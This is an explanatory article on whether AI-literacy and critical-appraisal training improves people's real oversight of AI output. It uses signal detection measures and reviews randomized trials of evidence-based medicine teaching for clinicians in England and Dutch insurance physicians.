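# Does training people to scrutinize AI output improve real oversight?

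## What checking AI output involves and how the effect of training is measured

Checking the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deciding whether to accept it, correct it or reject it. People do this when a chatbot drafts a contract, when a program suggests a diagnosis, and when a developer wants to know which of two answers from a new model is better. AI systems have become far more accurate in recent years, but they still make errors, usually in the same fluent prose as their correct output. Companies and governments therefore rely on people to catch these errors, and many also train those people. AI literacy training teaches how AI systems work, where they fail, and how to use and evaluate them. Those who pay for it generally assume that it will make trainees better at checking AI output at work.

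Whether they do is an empirical question, and a harder one than whether they pass the test at the end of the course.

### Who checks, and what a missed error costs

The largest group of people who check AI output are its users, such as the lawyer, programmer, doctor or student who asked for it and is about to act on it. They have to catch the specific false statement in the output in front of them before relying on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen when they don't. Lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Developers who skip the checking may deploy generated code with serious security holes, and a wrong suggestion can lead a patient or a professional to a misdiagnosis. The paper also examines 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection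 of reported AI failures. An incident counted as a failure of human checking only if three language models all labelled it as one. Such incidents grew in number between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they remained a sustained share of all reports. These figures can't show what fraction of errors users miss, because errors that users catch are rarely reported as incidents.

Annotators judge outputs that they have no use for. A developer pays them to choose the better of two answers, mark false statements or flag harmful ones, then uses their judgments to train or score a model. Annotators most need to catch answers that read well but are wrong. If enough annotators prefer such answers, the developer trains the model to produce more of them, and the mistake reaches everyone who uses the model. Missing an error harms nobody at the time, so the annotator receives no complaint.

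Auditors examine a system, or a company's evidence about a system, for someone else, such as a regulator, customer or board. They look for faults that may be rare and that the developer has not found or not disclosed. An auditor who misses one gives a faulty system a clean report, which may then make users less careful. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises certain AI systems, to appoint independent external experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance.

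The EU's AI Act of 2024, which that regulation amended, also relies on trained people to oversee AI in everyday use. Article 4 applies to both providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. It originally required them to ensure "to their best extent" a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*. Since 27 July 2026 they must instead "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and the European Union added that they need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual. Articles 14 and 26, both published on the European Commission's site, cover high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and "remain aware" of automation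 bias, the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for information. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The 2026 amendment kept the wording of both articles but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, so of these three duties only the literacy duty applies as of December 2026. The Commission's guidance, summarized in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025), states the underlying assumption that people need to understand AI systems to provide genuine oversight of them. No article sets a share of errors that an overseer must catch. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, adds that the awareness duty is difficult to enforce, and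 that the act's focus on providers means it deals poorly with design and context as causes of the bias.

### The ladder of outcomes

Medicine has the longest record of testing this sort of training, under the name of evidence-based medicine (EBM). A clinician who practises EBM asks a question, searches for relevant research, appraises it and applies it to the patient. Bala, Poklepović Peričić and colleagues (2021), in *What are the effects of teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)*, list monitoring one's own performance as a further step. The step that most resembles checking an AI output is critical appraisal, which means systematically judging research for validity, results and relevance to one's own decision. A doctor reading a drug trial asks whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, how large the benefit was, and whether the patients in the trial resembled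 the doctor's own patient. Some teachers cover this in a classroom apart from work (stand-alone teaching), and others use the learner's own cases (integrated teaching). Bala and colleagues gathered 22 systematic reviews of such teaching, covering 141 studies, and found consistent gains in knowledge but little evidence of a lasting influence on care.

A result like that only makes sense if one distinguishes between the possible outcomes of training. Evaluators commonly arrange them in levels, following the American training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick, who in 1959 proposed four: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. The version below divides learning into knowledge and skill, since a person can have knowledge without skill.

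| Rung | What the evaluator records | Example for someone who checks AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether trainees liked the course and thought it useful | A high score on the feedback form |
| Knowledge | What trainees can state afterwards | A correct explanation of why chatbots invent sources |
| Skill on a test | What trainees can do when an examiner asks them to | Finding the false citation in a sample brief |
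| Behaviour at work | What trainees do when nobody asks | Opening every cited case before filing a real brief |
| Results for patients or the public | What happens to other people | Fewer false citations reaching a court |

In medicine the fourth rung is called process of care, meaning what clinicians do for patients rather than what they know or how the patients fare. Bala and colleagues also track attitudes towards evidence-based medicine, which have no separate rung here. Their framework treats knowledge as a short-term outcome, attitude as a medium-term one and practice as a long-term one, which suggests why studies that stop when the course ends report so little about the upper rungs.

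A trainee can enjoy a course and learn very little, because a lively speaker earns good ratings whatever the audience retains. Knowing what kinds of errors AI makes is also not enough to find a specific one. A lawyer may know that language models invent cases and still have to search a legal database to find out that a particular case is invented. Someone who knows the same fact but doesn't know the law could confirm that a case exists, but not whether it supports the argument.

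The widest gap is probably between the test and the job. In a test, an examiner has asked the trainee to look for errors and set aside time for it, and the trainee has good reason to expect some. The examiner may also supply a scaffold, meaning support during the check, such as a checklist or the original source. At work, the output arrives between other tasks, most outputs are fine, and the trainee has to decide whether to check at all. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues insist on treating misplaced reliance as an action, not a feeling or an attitude. On their account, a programmer who accepts insecure code has relied on it too much, even if the programmer had the expertise to do otherwise. They note that skilled professionals do accept plausible errors when time is short. The programmer in this example would pass a skill test, and would also pass a questionnaire about trust in AI if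 they answered it sceptically.

Training can improve real oversight only if trainees apply what they learned to different material, in a different setting or at a later time, which researchers call transfer. Transfer can fail in any one of these respects alone. A trainee who spots invented citations on the afternoon of the course may miss an invented statistic that same afternoon, or may be skimming citations again a month later. A test that reuses the course's examples right after the last session measures almost no transfer.

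Better behaviour does not guarantee better results either. The extra checks may catch only errors that would have done no harm or that a colleague would have caught later. They take time away from other work. They can also lead a checker to reject good answers, as when a doctor who has learned to distrust a diagnostic program overrules it when it is right. Serious harms are also rare, so a trial may need a very large number of patients or cases to detect a real improvement.

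Better outcomes after training do not prove that the training worked. If fewer false citations reach the courts in the year after a training programme for lawyers, the lawyers may have become more careful, or the developer may have released a model that invents fewer citations. Because models now change within months, a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about training. Comparing the trained lawyers with an untrained group that uses the same model over the same period removes most of the problem.

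### Catching more errors and telling right from wrong

An evaluator measuring the effect of training can count the wrong thing, because a checker can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Some researchers, including Ibrahim and colleagues, also call it over-reliance when someone gives an AI system a task they should not have given it, but the narrower definition is easier to measure. Research on automation also distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it.

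Training that makes people more suspicious will tend to reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance. A checker who rejects everything never over-relies, but is useless. Evaluators should therefore distinguish discrimination, which is how well a checker tells wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is the checker's general readiness to reject outputs regardless of their quality.

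Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals in noise, provides a measure for each. In the theory, every output seems suspicious to the checker to some degree. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. The checker sets a threshold and flags every output that exceeds it. Discrimination is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and the average for correct ones, and response bias is the position of the threshold.

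The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the checker flags. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, in units of standard deviation: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.1) is about −1.28 and z(0.7) is about 0.52. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

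A d′ (read "d-prime") of 0 means the checker flags right and wrong outputs at the same rate, which is guessing, and higher values mean the checker is better at telling them apart. A positive c means the checker is reluctant to flag outputs, a negative c means the checker flags them readily, and a c of 0 means the checker leans neither way.

Suppose that a checker reviews 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, takes a course, and then reviews another 100 of the same kind.

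| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged, of 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Right outputs flagged, of 90 | 9 | 27 |
| Hit rate | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| d′ (discrimination) | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| c (response bias) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 86 | 70 |

Before the course, d′ is 0 − (−1.28), or 1.28, and c is half of that, or 0.64. After it, the two z values are 0.524 and −0.524, so d′ is 1.05 and c is 0. The checker now catches two more errors but is worse at distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones. Over-reliance has fallen from five cases to three, while under-reliance has tripled from nine to 27. The share of flags that point to a real error has also fallen, from about one in three (5 of 14) to about one in five (7 of 34).

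An evaluator who tested the checker only on wrong outputs would see success rise from 50% to 70% and would call the training effective, while one who looked only at overall accuracy would see it drop from 86% to 70% and might call the training harmful. Which verdict is fairer depends partly on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. The checker caught two more errors but raised 18 more false alarms, which may be worthwhile in a hospital where a missed error could kill someone. However, the formulas show that if discrimination had stayed at 1.28 while the threshold moved far enough to catch the same seven errors, the checker would have flagged about 20 right outputs instead of 27. Simply telling the checker to flag more often might have achieved that without any course.

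Calculating these measures requires knowing which outputs are wrong, which nobody knows in ordinary work. Researchers therefore usually insert errors deliberately, called planted errors, and measure how many the checkers detect. With only 10 wrong outputs in each round, the standard error of each d′ in the example is roughly 0.44, so a fall of 0.23 in one person could easily be chance. A study needs many checkers or many planted errors to distinguish a change in discrimination from noise. Analysts also have to adjust rates of 0 or 1 slightly before calculating the measures, because z is infinite at those rates. The calculation covers omission errors only if researchers also plant problems that the AI system fails to mention.

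## Half-day workshops for clinicians in England

Medical schools and hospitals taught critical appraisal for years before anyone tested the teaching rigorously. By 2004, four systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on one question, had together found only one randomized trial. *Critical appraisal skills training for health care professionals* (Taylor, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) reported another, the largest up to that time.

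The researchers invited 1,305 health professionals in south-west England to a half-day workshop and told them that signing up meant joining an evaluation. The 145 who joined were general practitioners, hospital doctors, members of allied professions, and health service managers. A computer-generated code assigned 73 of them to a workshop and 72 to a waiting list. Both groups had asked for the course, so the trial did not compare keen clinicians with indifferent ones. Its results may not apply to the nine in ten who did not sign up.

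Both groups took the tests about six months into the trial, which was about a month before the waiting-list group had its own workshop. Neither group took them at the start, because taking a test once can raise a person's score the next time.

### What the workshop taught and how the researchers scored it

The workshop followed the Critical Appraisal Skills Programme, a widely used British format based on methods from McMaster University in Canada. One to two weeks beforehand, participants received a published systematic review, a description of a clinical situation and a glossary, with advice to spend at least an hour on them. The workshop lasted three hours. Tutors first gave a talk on evidence-based medicine and a checklist for judging systematic reviews. Small groups then appraised the review for an hour. In the last hour, everyone discussed and voted on whether its findings applied to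 the clinical situation. Participants later received the slides and checklist by post.

The knowledge test had six questions with three parts each, and participants answered every part "true", "false" or "don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and "don't know" 0, so totals could range from −18 to +18 and random guessing would average zero. Seven statements measured attitudes to evidence (7 to 35 points) and six measured confidence in appraising it (6 to 30 points).

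For the appraisal test, participants wrote a critique of a systematic review that the workshop had not used. Two of the researchers, who did not know which participants had been trained, scored each critique from 1 to 5 on its treatment of the review's methods, results and relevance. Their scores agreed well on a sample of 20 critiques, with correlations of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.70. Participants also reported how much they read and which sources they used to solve healthcare problems.

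The critique required some transfer, since the article was new and six months had passed, but participants wrote it because an examiner had asked them to. It also could not show whether they could tell sound articles from flawed ones, because a person who lists the flaws of one article well might list just as many in a sound one. The questions about reading came closest to behaviour at work, but they relied on participants' own accounts, and the researchers did not examine any patient care.

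### The results after six months

| Outcome and range | Workshop group | Waiting list | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (−18 to 18) | 9.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 (0.6 to 4.6) |
| Appraising results (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 (0.01 to 2.4) |
| Appraising methods (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 (−0.8 to 1.9) |
| Appraising relevance (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.3 (−0.8 to 1.4) |
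| Attitude (7 to 35) | 25.0 | 24.8 | 0.04 (−1.5 to 1.6) |
| Confidence (6 to 30) | 15.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 (−0.5 to 3.3) |

The differences in the last column don't match a simple subtraction because the researchers adjusted them for characteristics such as age and previous training. The confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

Knowledge scores rose by 2.6 points, equivalent to correcting one or two wrong answers. Trained participants also scored 1.2 points higher on appraising the results of a review. The intervals for methods, relevance, attitude and confidence all include zero.

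The trial compared 16 aspects of reading and evidence seeking, and only one clearly differed in the main analysis. Trained participants reported using the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews, somewhat more often (p = 0.05). A second analysis compared people who had actually attended a workshop with people who had not. The share of articles for which people read only the abstract was 12 percentage points higher among attenders. That might be sensible sifting, but it's an odd result for a course on reading papers closely.

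With 22 comparisons and no correction for their number, chance alone should produce about one "significant" result. The knowledge gain is probably not due to chance, since its interval is well above zero. The gain in appraising results is much less certain, because its interval starts at 0.01 and, in the analysis by attendance, includes zero (−0.2 to 2.4).

Running seven workshops for 88 people cost £22,460, or about £250 per person, of which £140 covered participants' own time and expenses. Small workshops cost more per person, with one for five participants costing £388 each, compared with £196 each for one with 18.

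### How large the knowledge gain was

Taylor and colleagues call the improvement in knowledge small. They write that a difference of 2.0 to 3.0 points corresponds to 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, which would put it below the 0.4 that they count as a "moderate" effect. (Dividing a difference by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores, lets readers compare tests with different scales.)

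Their own table contradicts this. The standard deviation of the knowledge scores was 5.3 in the workshop group and 5.1 on the waiting list, or about 5.2 overall:

adjusted difference: 2.6 / 5.2 = 0.50

unadjusted difference: (9.7 − 8.0) / 5.2 = 0.33

The paper's conversion would be right only if the standard deviation were about 10. The adjusted gain is therefore moderate by the paper's definition, with an interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The workshop seems to have improved knowledge more than its evaluators concluded.

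The appraisal marks have a different problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can hardly exceed 2, its value when half the people score 1 and half score 5. Four of the six standard deviations reported for these marks are above 2, and a fifth is too large for its average. The paper must misreport either the scale or the standard deviations, so readers can't tell from it how large a gain of 1.2 is.

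### What the missing participants do to the result

Only 52 of the 73 people assigned to a workshop attended one. The researchers received questionnaires from 44 of the 73 (60%) and from 61 of the 72 people on the waiting list (85%). They received the critique, which took more effort, from 21 people in the workshop group (29%) and 43 on the waiting list (60%).

Randomization makes the full groups of 73 and 72 alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, but it does not ensure that the 21 and 43 participants who returned a critique were alike. The main analysis kept participants in their assigned groups whether or not they attended, which addresses the 21 absences but not the missing critiques.

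An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose the workshop taught nothing and only the most able people in each group returned the critique. The comparison would then be between the top 29% of one group and the top 60% of the other. If ability follows a bell curve, the top 29% would score about 0.54 standard deviations higher. The same reasoning for the questionnaires gives a difference of 0.36 standard deviations, slightly more than the unadjusted gap in knowledge.

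Real selection was surely weaker than that, and it may have been in the opposite direction. Taylor and colleagues suspect that trained people were more reluctant to return the tests because they had "more to lose" from a poor score, and they conclude that the direction of any bias is uncertain. People who returned the tests had similar characteristics at the start to those who didn't. But without an initial test, the researchers could not check whether they had also started with the same knowledge or appraisal skill, which matter most here.

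The losses also made real effects harder to detect. With all 145 participants, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.47 standard deviations. That threshold rises to about 0.55 for the questionnaires that came back and about 0.75 for the critiques. So the workshop could have improved the appraisal of methods by a useful amount that the trial failed to detect. The interval for that outcome extends to 1.9 points, nearly half the length of the scale. The finding on attitudes is more informative, because its interval excludes any gain above roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

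Other trials of short workshops have had mixed results. *Evidence-based medicine training during residency* (Feldstein, Maenner and colleagues, 2010) randomly assigned 23 of 48 American hospital residents to a four-hour interactive workshop. Scores on a 25-item test rose in both groups over the next two years of residency, with no difference between them. If the researchers had tested only the residents who attended, they would probably have credited the workshop with the whole rise. A randomized trial with medical students, *Critical Appraisal Skills Training to Undergraduate Medical Students* (2022), found gains in knowledge and attitudes after a half-day online workshop. Its students also had multimedia material they could go back to, which may explain the better result.

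### What the reviews found, and what their studies measured

Cochrane, an international organization that produces systematic reviews of health care, first reviewed this teaching in 2001. The Effective Health Care Alliance Programme summarized an early version of the review in *Does teaching critical appraisal to health professionals improve practice or patient outcomes?* (2004). Only one trial was available, with 44 American doctors. Knowledge rose by 25% in the trained group and 6% in the other, but the trial did not assess care or patients' health. The summary advised against expanding such teaching without rigorous evaluation.

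Cochrane's updated review, *Teaching critical appraisal skills in healthcare settings*, by Horsley and colleagues, covers searches up to June 2011. The reviewers screened 11,057 titles and abstracts and included three studies, with 272 people in total. Two of the studies found significant gains in knowledge. None measured process of care or patient outcomes, although the reviewers had looked for both.

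The review included only three studies, partly because its criteria were strict. It excluded students and accepted measures of knowledge only from objective, validated tests. SUPPORT Summaries (2016) describes the three interventions as a journal club with a half-day workshop, a package of reading materials with email discussions, and a half-day workshop of the British kind. The last was tested in the trial in south-west England, which accounts for 145 of the review's 272 participants. The review is therefore much less independent of that trial than it may look, and the trial's missing participants are a problem for the review too. SUPPORT Summaries rates the certainty of the evidence as low for knowledge and very low for appraisal skills.

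Broader reviews include many more studies, but hardly any of those studies measured the training's effect on patients. In *Evidence-based practice educational intervention studies*, Albarqouni, Hoffmann and Glasziou (2018) collected 85 studies that compared trained health professionals or students with a control group, and recorded what each study measured and how. In about three-quarters of the studies, the training covered critical appraisal.

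| Outcome | Studies that measured it, of 85 | Of these, by self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 52 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 39 | 0 |
| Attitudes | 35 | 35 |
| Behaviour | 19 | 18 |
| Confidence in one's own ability | 15 | 15 |
| Reaction to the course | 7 | 7 |
| Benefit to patients | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the 85 studies measured behaviour without relying on self-reports. Self-reports are a particular worry after a course, because the course teaches people which answers are the good ones. A nurse who has just learned that professionals should search the literature may report more searching without doing any more of it. Hecht, Buhse and Meyer (2016), in *Effectiveness of training in evidence-based medicine skills for healthcare professionals*, reviewed 13 studies with 1,120 participants, mostly nurses and therapists. In several of the studies, trainees reported applying evidence more, usually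 on a questionnaire and in one case in an activity diary. Because these reports all reflected the trainees' own perceptions, the reviewers concluded that the effect on practice was unknown.

The 2021 overview by Bala and colleagues reports positive changes in behaviour among both students and qualified professionals, but many of the reviews behind that finding mixed self-reports with objective measures or didn't specify which they had used. They rated 17 of the 22 reviews they included as critically low in quality. Of the 141 underlying studies, 60 appeared in more than one review, so reviews that agree may be counting the same studies.

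One of the 22 reviews did report better outcomes for patients, including changes in rates of pressure ulcers and catheter infections. Its studies were not randomized, and many had no control group. Some of the programmes also lasted up to two years and had participants do a project on their own ward. If a team studies the evidence on pressure ulcers, changes how it turns patients and then sees fewer ulcers, the improvement may be due more to the project than to anything the team learned about appraising research. A ward might have achieved the same result by adopting a good protocol.

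A 2024 overview of teaching for healthcare students, *Interventions, methods and outcome measures used in teaching evidence-based practice*, found that studies still mostly measured attitudes, skills and knowledge, and very rarely measured benefit to patients.

### No effect on practice, or no study of it

The trial and reviews above don't show that critical appraisal training fails to change practice, though people often summarize the literature that way. To show that training has no worthwhile effect on care, a study has to measure care and produce a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude such an effect. None of the three studies in the Cochrane review measured care, so their results are equally compatible with a large benefit, no benefit and some harm.

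The gains in knowledge do not show that practice improved, either. As Bala and colleagues point out, care also depends on whether a treatment is available and whether the patient wants it.

Few researchers measured the effect of this teaching on patients, which Albarqouni and colleagues consider nearly impossible because the effect comes late and because the team and the health system influence outcomes far more than one clinician's training does. A rough calculation supports them. If a workshop raised the share of clinicians' decisions that agree with good evidence from 60% to 65%, a trial would need about 1,470 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would need more if each clinician contributed several decisions, since one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

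A rise of five percentage points is also optimistic. Participants in south-west England reported looking at about one article a week to solve a healthcare problem. If a clinician makes a hundred decisions a week and a paper informs one of them, even a perfect workshop could improve only about 1% of decisions, at least until the clinician applies what each paper taught to later patients. Detecting a rise from 60% to 61% would take about 37,500 decisions in each group.

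A few trials have measured what professionals do, which is easier than measuring what happens to patients. *Efficacy of a training program to support the application of the Guideline* (Lühnen, Berger-Höger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with organizations in German-speaking countries that write health information for the public. Nine received a guideline on writing such information and a 31-hour online course, much of it on appraising studies. Another nine received only the guideline. Each organization then wrote a piece of health information on a topic of its choice, and raters who did not know which group it came from scored it against the guideline's recommendations.

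Organizations that received 31 hours of training still earned only 30.2% of the available marks on average, compared with 22.7% for the others. The difference of 7.6 percentage points has an interval from −0.2 to 15.3 (p = 0.055). The researchers wanted 26 organizations but could recruit only 18, and 16 of those delivered a text. The data fit a gain of 15 points about as well as they fit no gain, so they don't show that the training had no effect.

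### Whether a three-hour course is a fair test

Defenders of critical appraisal teaching can reply that these trials tested a weak version of it. Taylor and colleagues say that no one could realistically expect a half-day workshop to change professional behaviour on its own. The Cochrane reviewers limit their conclusion to "low-intensity" teaching, which they think may bring modest gains. Khan and Coomarasamy argued in *A hierarchy of effective teaching and learning to acquire competence* (2006) that stand-alone teaching is less effective than integrated teaching, although they based this largely on counting which studies had favourable results.

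The failure of a half-day workshop seems to be weak evidence about what a five-day course would achieve. But the half-day workshop was worth testing, because it was one of the most widely used formats and health services were paying for it in the belief that it would improve practice. If its defenders accept that it was never likely to do so, they still need evidence that the longer, more expensive course would.

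A second defence is that many evaluation methods are not sensitive enough to register what a course achieves, as Flores-Mateo and Argimon (2007) warn in *Evidence based practice in postgraduate healthcare education*. In their review of 24 studies, effects on skills, attitudes and behaviour measured separately were between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. Tests that combined knowledge and skills in one score gave larger effects, up to 1.32. Two studies with large effects had used well-validated tests, so cruder tests may well have missed some learning elsewhere. Better tests of knowledge would still not answer the question about care.

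The argument that the measures were too insensitive to detect an effect is stronger for practice itself. If only one decision in a hundred involves reading a paper, a trial that averages over all hundred will miss any effect. Researchers would do better to find the occasions when clinicians consulted research and check how well they used it. As far as the reviews show, hardly anyone has done this.

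*'It depends'* (2024), a review of systematic reviews, found that most strategies for getting research into clinical practice had small effects, usually on processes of care, with much less evidence of any change for patients. By that standard, a workshop that changed practice slightly would be an ordinary success, and detecting the change would require a large trial.

Taylor and colleagues suggest a more modest purpose for the workshop. Specialists now publish ready-made appraisals of research, so a short course may be most useful for making clinicians aware of them. The greater use of the Cochrane Library is consistent with this idea, but it is a single self-reported result of borderline statistical significance.

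Longer courses are the obvious next thing to test, and two trials show that such tests can measure practice. *A Clinically Integrated Post-Graduate Training Programme in Evidence-Based Medicine versus ‘No Intervention’* (Kok, Hoving and colleagues, 2013) compared a five-day course with no course and examined physicians' disability evaluations. *Does integrated training in evidence-based medicine (EBM) in the general practice (GP)* (Kortekaas, Bartelink and colleagues, 2016) checked whether trainee general practitioners followed guidelines, and found no significant difference between integrated and stand-alone teaching. Both groups in the 2016 trial received training, so it cannot show whether either kind is better than none.

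## Longer courses for Dutch physicians and Ugandan schoolchildren

Supporters of longer courses tend to argue that where people learn matters as well as how long. Coomarasamy and Khan (2004), in *What is the evidence that postgraduate teaching in evidence based medicine changes anything?*, reviewed 23 studies of doctors who had finished medical school. They concluded that stand-alone teaching improved knowledge but not skills, attitudes or behaviour, while integrated teaching improved all four. They recommended moving the teaching from the classroom into clinical practice.

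Their explanation is plausible. In a classroom, the organisers choose the topic, the doctor practises on a hypothetical patient, and much of the learning fades before the doctor needs it for a real one. On a ward, the doctor starts from a question that needs an answer, runs into the practical obstacles, and uses the result straight away.

The evidence for the explanation was much weaker than the recommendation suggests. None of the 23 studies compared the two kinds of teaching with each other, as Kulier, Khan and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *A cluster randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effectiveness*, the protocol for a later trial. Eighteen studies tested stand-alone teaching and five tested integrated teaching, with different doctors, courses and tests. The reviewers then counted how many of each kind had succeeded:

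| Studies that measured behaviour | Stand-alone: improved | Integrated: improved |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Other studies | 3 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

If the kind of teaching made no difference and two of the four randomized trials happened to succeed, both successes would still be trials of integrated teaching one time in six. The other three integrated studies had no control group. One of the two stand-alone trials was the half-day workshop in south-west England, which had many missing participants. When the same two authors described their review again in *A hierarchy of effective teaching and learning to acquire competence*, they counted three randomized trials instead of four, only one of them on integrated teaching.

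The measures of behaviour were also poor. According to the tables in Coomarasamy and Khan's review, only three of the 14 studies used anything besides the doctors' own accounts. All three reported an improvement, and one tested a stand-alone series of ten workshops for residents. Its researchers analysed recordings of the residents talking with their supervisors and found that the residents used more concepts from evidence-based medicine. Three studies can't settle much, but they give no reason to prefer teaching on the ward to stand-alone courses.

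### Five course days for Dutch insurance physicians

Kok and colleagues ran a stronger test in the Netherlands, where they trained physicians who assess disability benefit claims. These physicians judge what a claimant can still do despite illness and explain their judgment in a written report. Labour experts then estimate how much earning capacity the claimant has lost. The physicians relied mostly on their own expertise, although research on prognosis or treatment could often inform their judgments.

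All of the institute's roughly 700 physicians had to belong to regional groups that discussed cases, and the group leaders invited two or three volunteers from each. An independent researcher randomly assigned 54 groups to the course or a one-year waiting list, so that 67 physicians took the course and 65 waited. Assigning whole groups made trained physicians less likely to pass on what they had learned to colleagues in the comparison group.

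The course had five days of teaching spread over six months. The physicians started by asking questions and searching for guidelines and reviews, then appraised studies of treatment, prognosis, causes and diagnosis. They did homework before each course day, some on invented cases and some on cases from their own work, and received feedback between sessions. They recorded each step in a logbook and discussed with tutors how to report evidence in daily practice. They got full access to a university hospital's electronic library. To receive professional credit, they had to attend all five days.

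Three months after the course, the researchers collected every disability report that the physicians in both groups had written during two weeks in February 2010. A report could earn one point for each of six features:

1. It contained evidence from research.
2. It posed a recognizable question.
3. It described a search.
4. It drew on a suitable source.
5. It evaluated the quality of the evidence.
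6. It used the evidence to support its conclusion.

The researchers had decided beforehand that three points would count as adequate. Of the trained physicians' reports, 16.7% reached that level, compared with 7.0% in the untrained group, a difference of 9.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 15.9). The physicians averaged about 17 reports each over the two weeks, which works out to about 2.8 adequate reports per trained physician and about 1.2 per untrained physician.

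Most of the reports concerned routine cases in which the physicians saw no need for research, which may be why the gain from five days of teaching looks small. Kok and colleagues believe that the share would be much higher among cases that called for evidence. They found it too difficult to define those cases, so nobody knows whether the physicians used the additional evidence where it was most useful.

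Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, though the trial had less information than its 1,680 reports suggest. Reports by the same physician resembled each other closely. The intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 when reports by one physician are no more alike than any others and 1 when they are identical, was 0.5, while the researchers had planned for 0.1. The usual correction gives:

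1,680 / (1 + 15.8 × 0.5) ≈ 190

The reports therefore carried about as much information as 190 unrelated ones. Treating each physician's average as a single observation, with 50 physicians per group and the published standard deviations of 19.0 and 11.2, gives almost exactly the published interval:

9.7 ± 1.96 × √(19.0²/50 + 11.2²/50) = 9.7 ± 6.1

The physicians also took the Fresno test, a validated test of knowledge and skills in evidence-based medicine with a maximum score of 212, and answered questionnaires on a scale from 1 to 5. Each cell below lists the trained group first.

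| Outcome | Before the course | At 7 months | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresno test | 94 / 89 | 128 / 95 | 122 / 93 |
| Confidence in using evidence | 2.6 / 2.8 | 3.2 / 2.7 | 3.1 / 2.6 |
| Attitude to evidence | 4.0 / 3.9 | 4.0 / 3.9 | 4.0 / 3.8 |
| Intention to use evidence | 3.9 / 3.8 | 3.9 / 3.8 | 3.7 / 3.6 |
| Self-reported use of evidence | 3.2 / 3.2 | 3.5 / 3.3 | 3.6 / 3.3 |

The gain on the Fresno test was more than one standard deviation, well above the average of 0.44 that Kok and colleagues cite for such courses. It brought the trained physicians more than halfway from a typical novice's score (about 96) to a typical expert's (about 148). Many still struggled with concepts such as the difference between an odds ratio and a relative risk.

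The physicians' intention to use evidence did not change, probably because it was already high. Insurance physicians told the researchers that evidence helps prevent appeals and strengthens their position against the opinions of hospital specialists. These physicians seem to have already had a reason to use research, and the course seems to have made them better able to do it. If so, the course might achieve much less with people who have no such reason.

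The physicians' questionnaire answers showed a much smaller effect than their reports did, although one would expect trained people to exaggerate how much they apply a course. At seven months, the trained physicians did not say they used significantly more evidence than the others, and at 12 months they said they used only slightly more.

### What the Dutch result leaves open

The participants were volunteers, and Kok et al. acknowledge that many were probably enthusiasts. The course might therefore do less for the roughly four in five colleagues who did not take part.

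A more serious problem is that the physicians knew in advance when the researchers would collect their reports, and had to supply them personally. Both groups knew, so this alone can't explain the difference, but only the trained physicians had spent six months learning what a good evidence-based report looked like. Kok and colleagues strongly believe that asking for reports leads physicians to use more evidence if they are capable of it. The result therefore shows that trained physicians can use evidence on real cases under real time pressure when they know their reports will be collected, but we still don't know how they write reports the rest of the time.

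The scoring favoured people who wrote down what they did. A physician who read and followed a guideline without describing the question or the search could score lower than a colleague who had learned to document both. A report could also earn three points for including some evidence, a question and a search, even if the physician neither evaluated the evidence nor used it in the conclusion. The trial offers only indirect evidence that critical appraisal improved, and the researchers did not check whether the trained physicians' decisions about claimants were more accurate.

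The physicians also had to say which of their reports used evidence. Blinded assistants scored those, and the rest received zero. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the reports that received zero and found no evidence in any of them, but up to about 6% of such reports could still have used it. If untrained physicians were less likely to recognize or mention that they had used evidence, the trial's estimate of the effect is somewhat too high.

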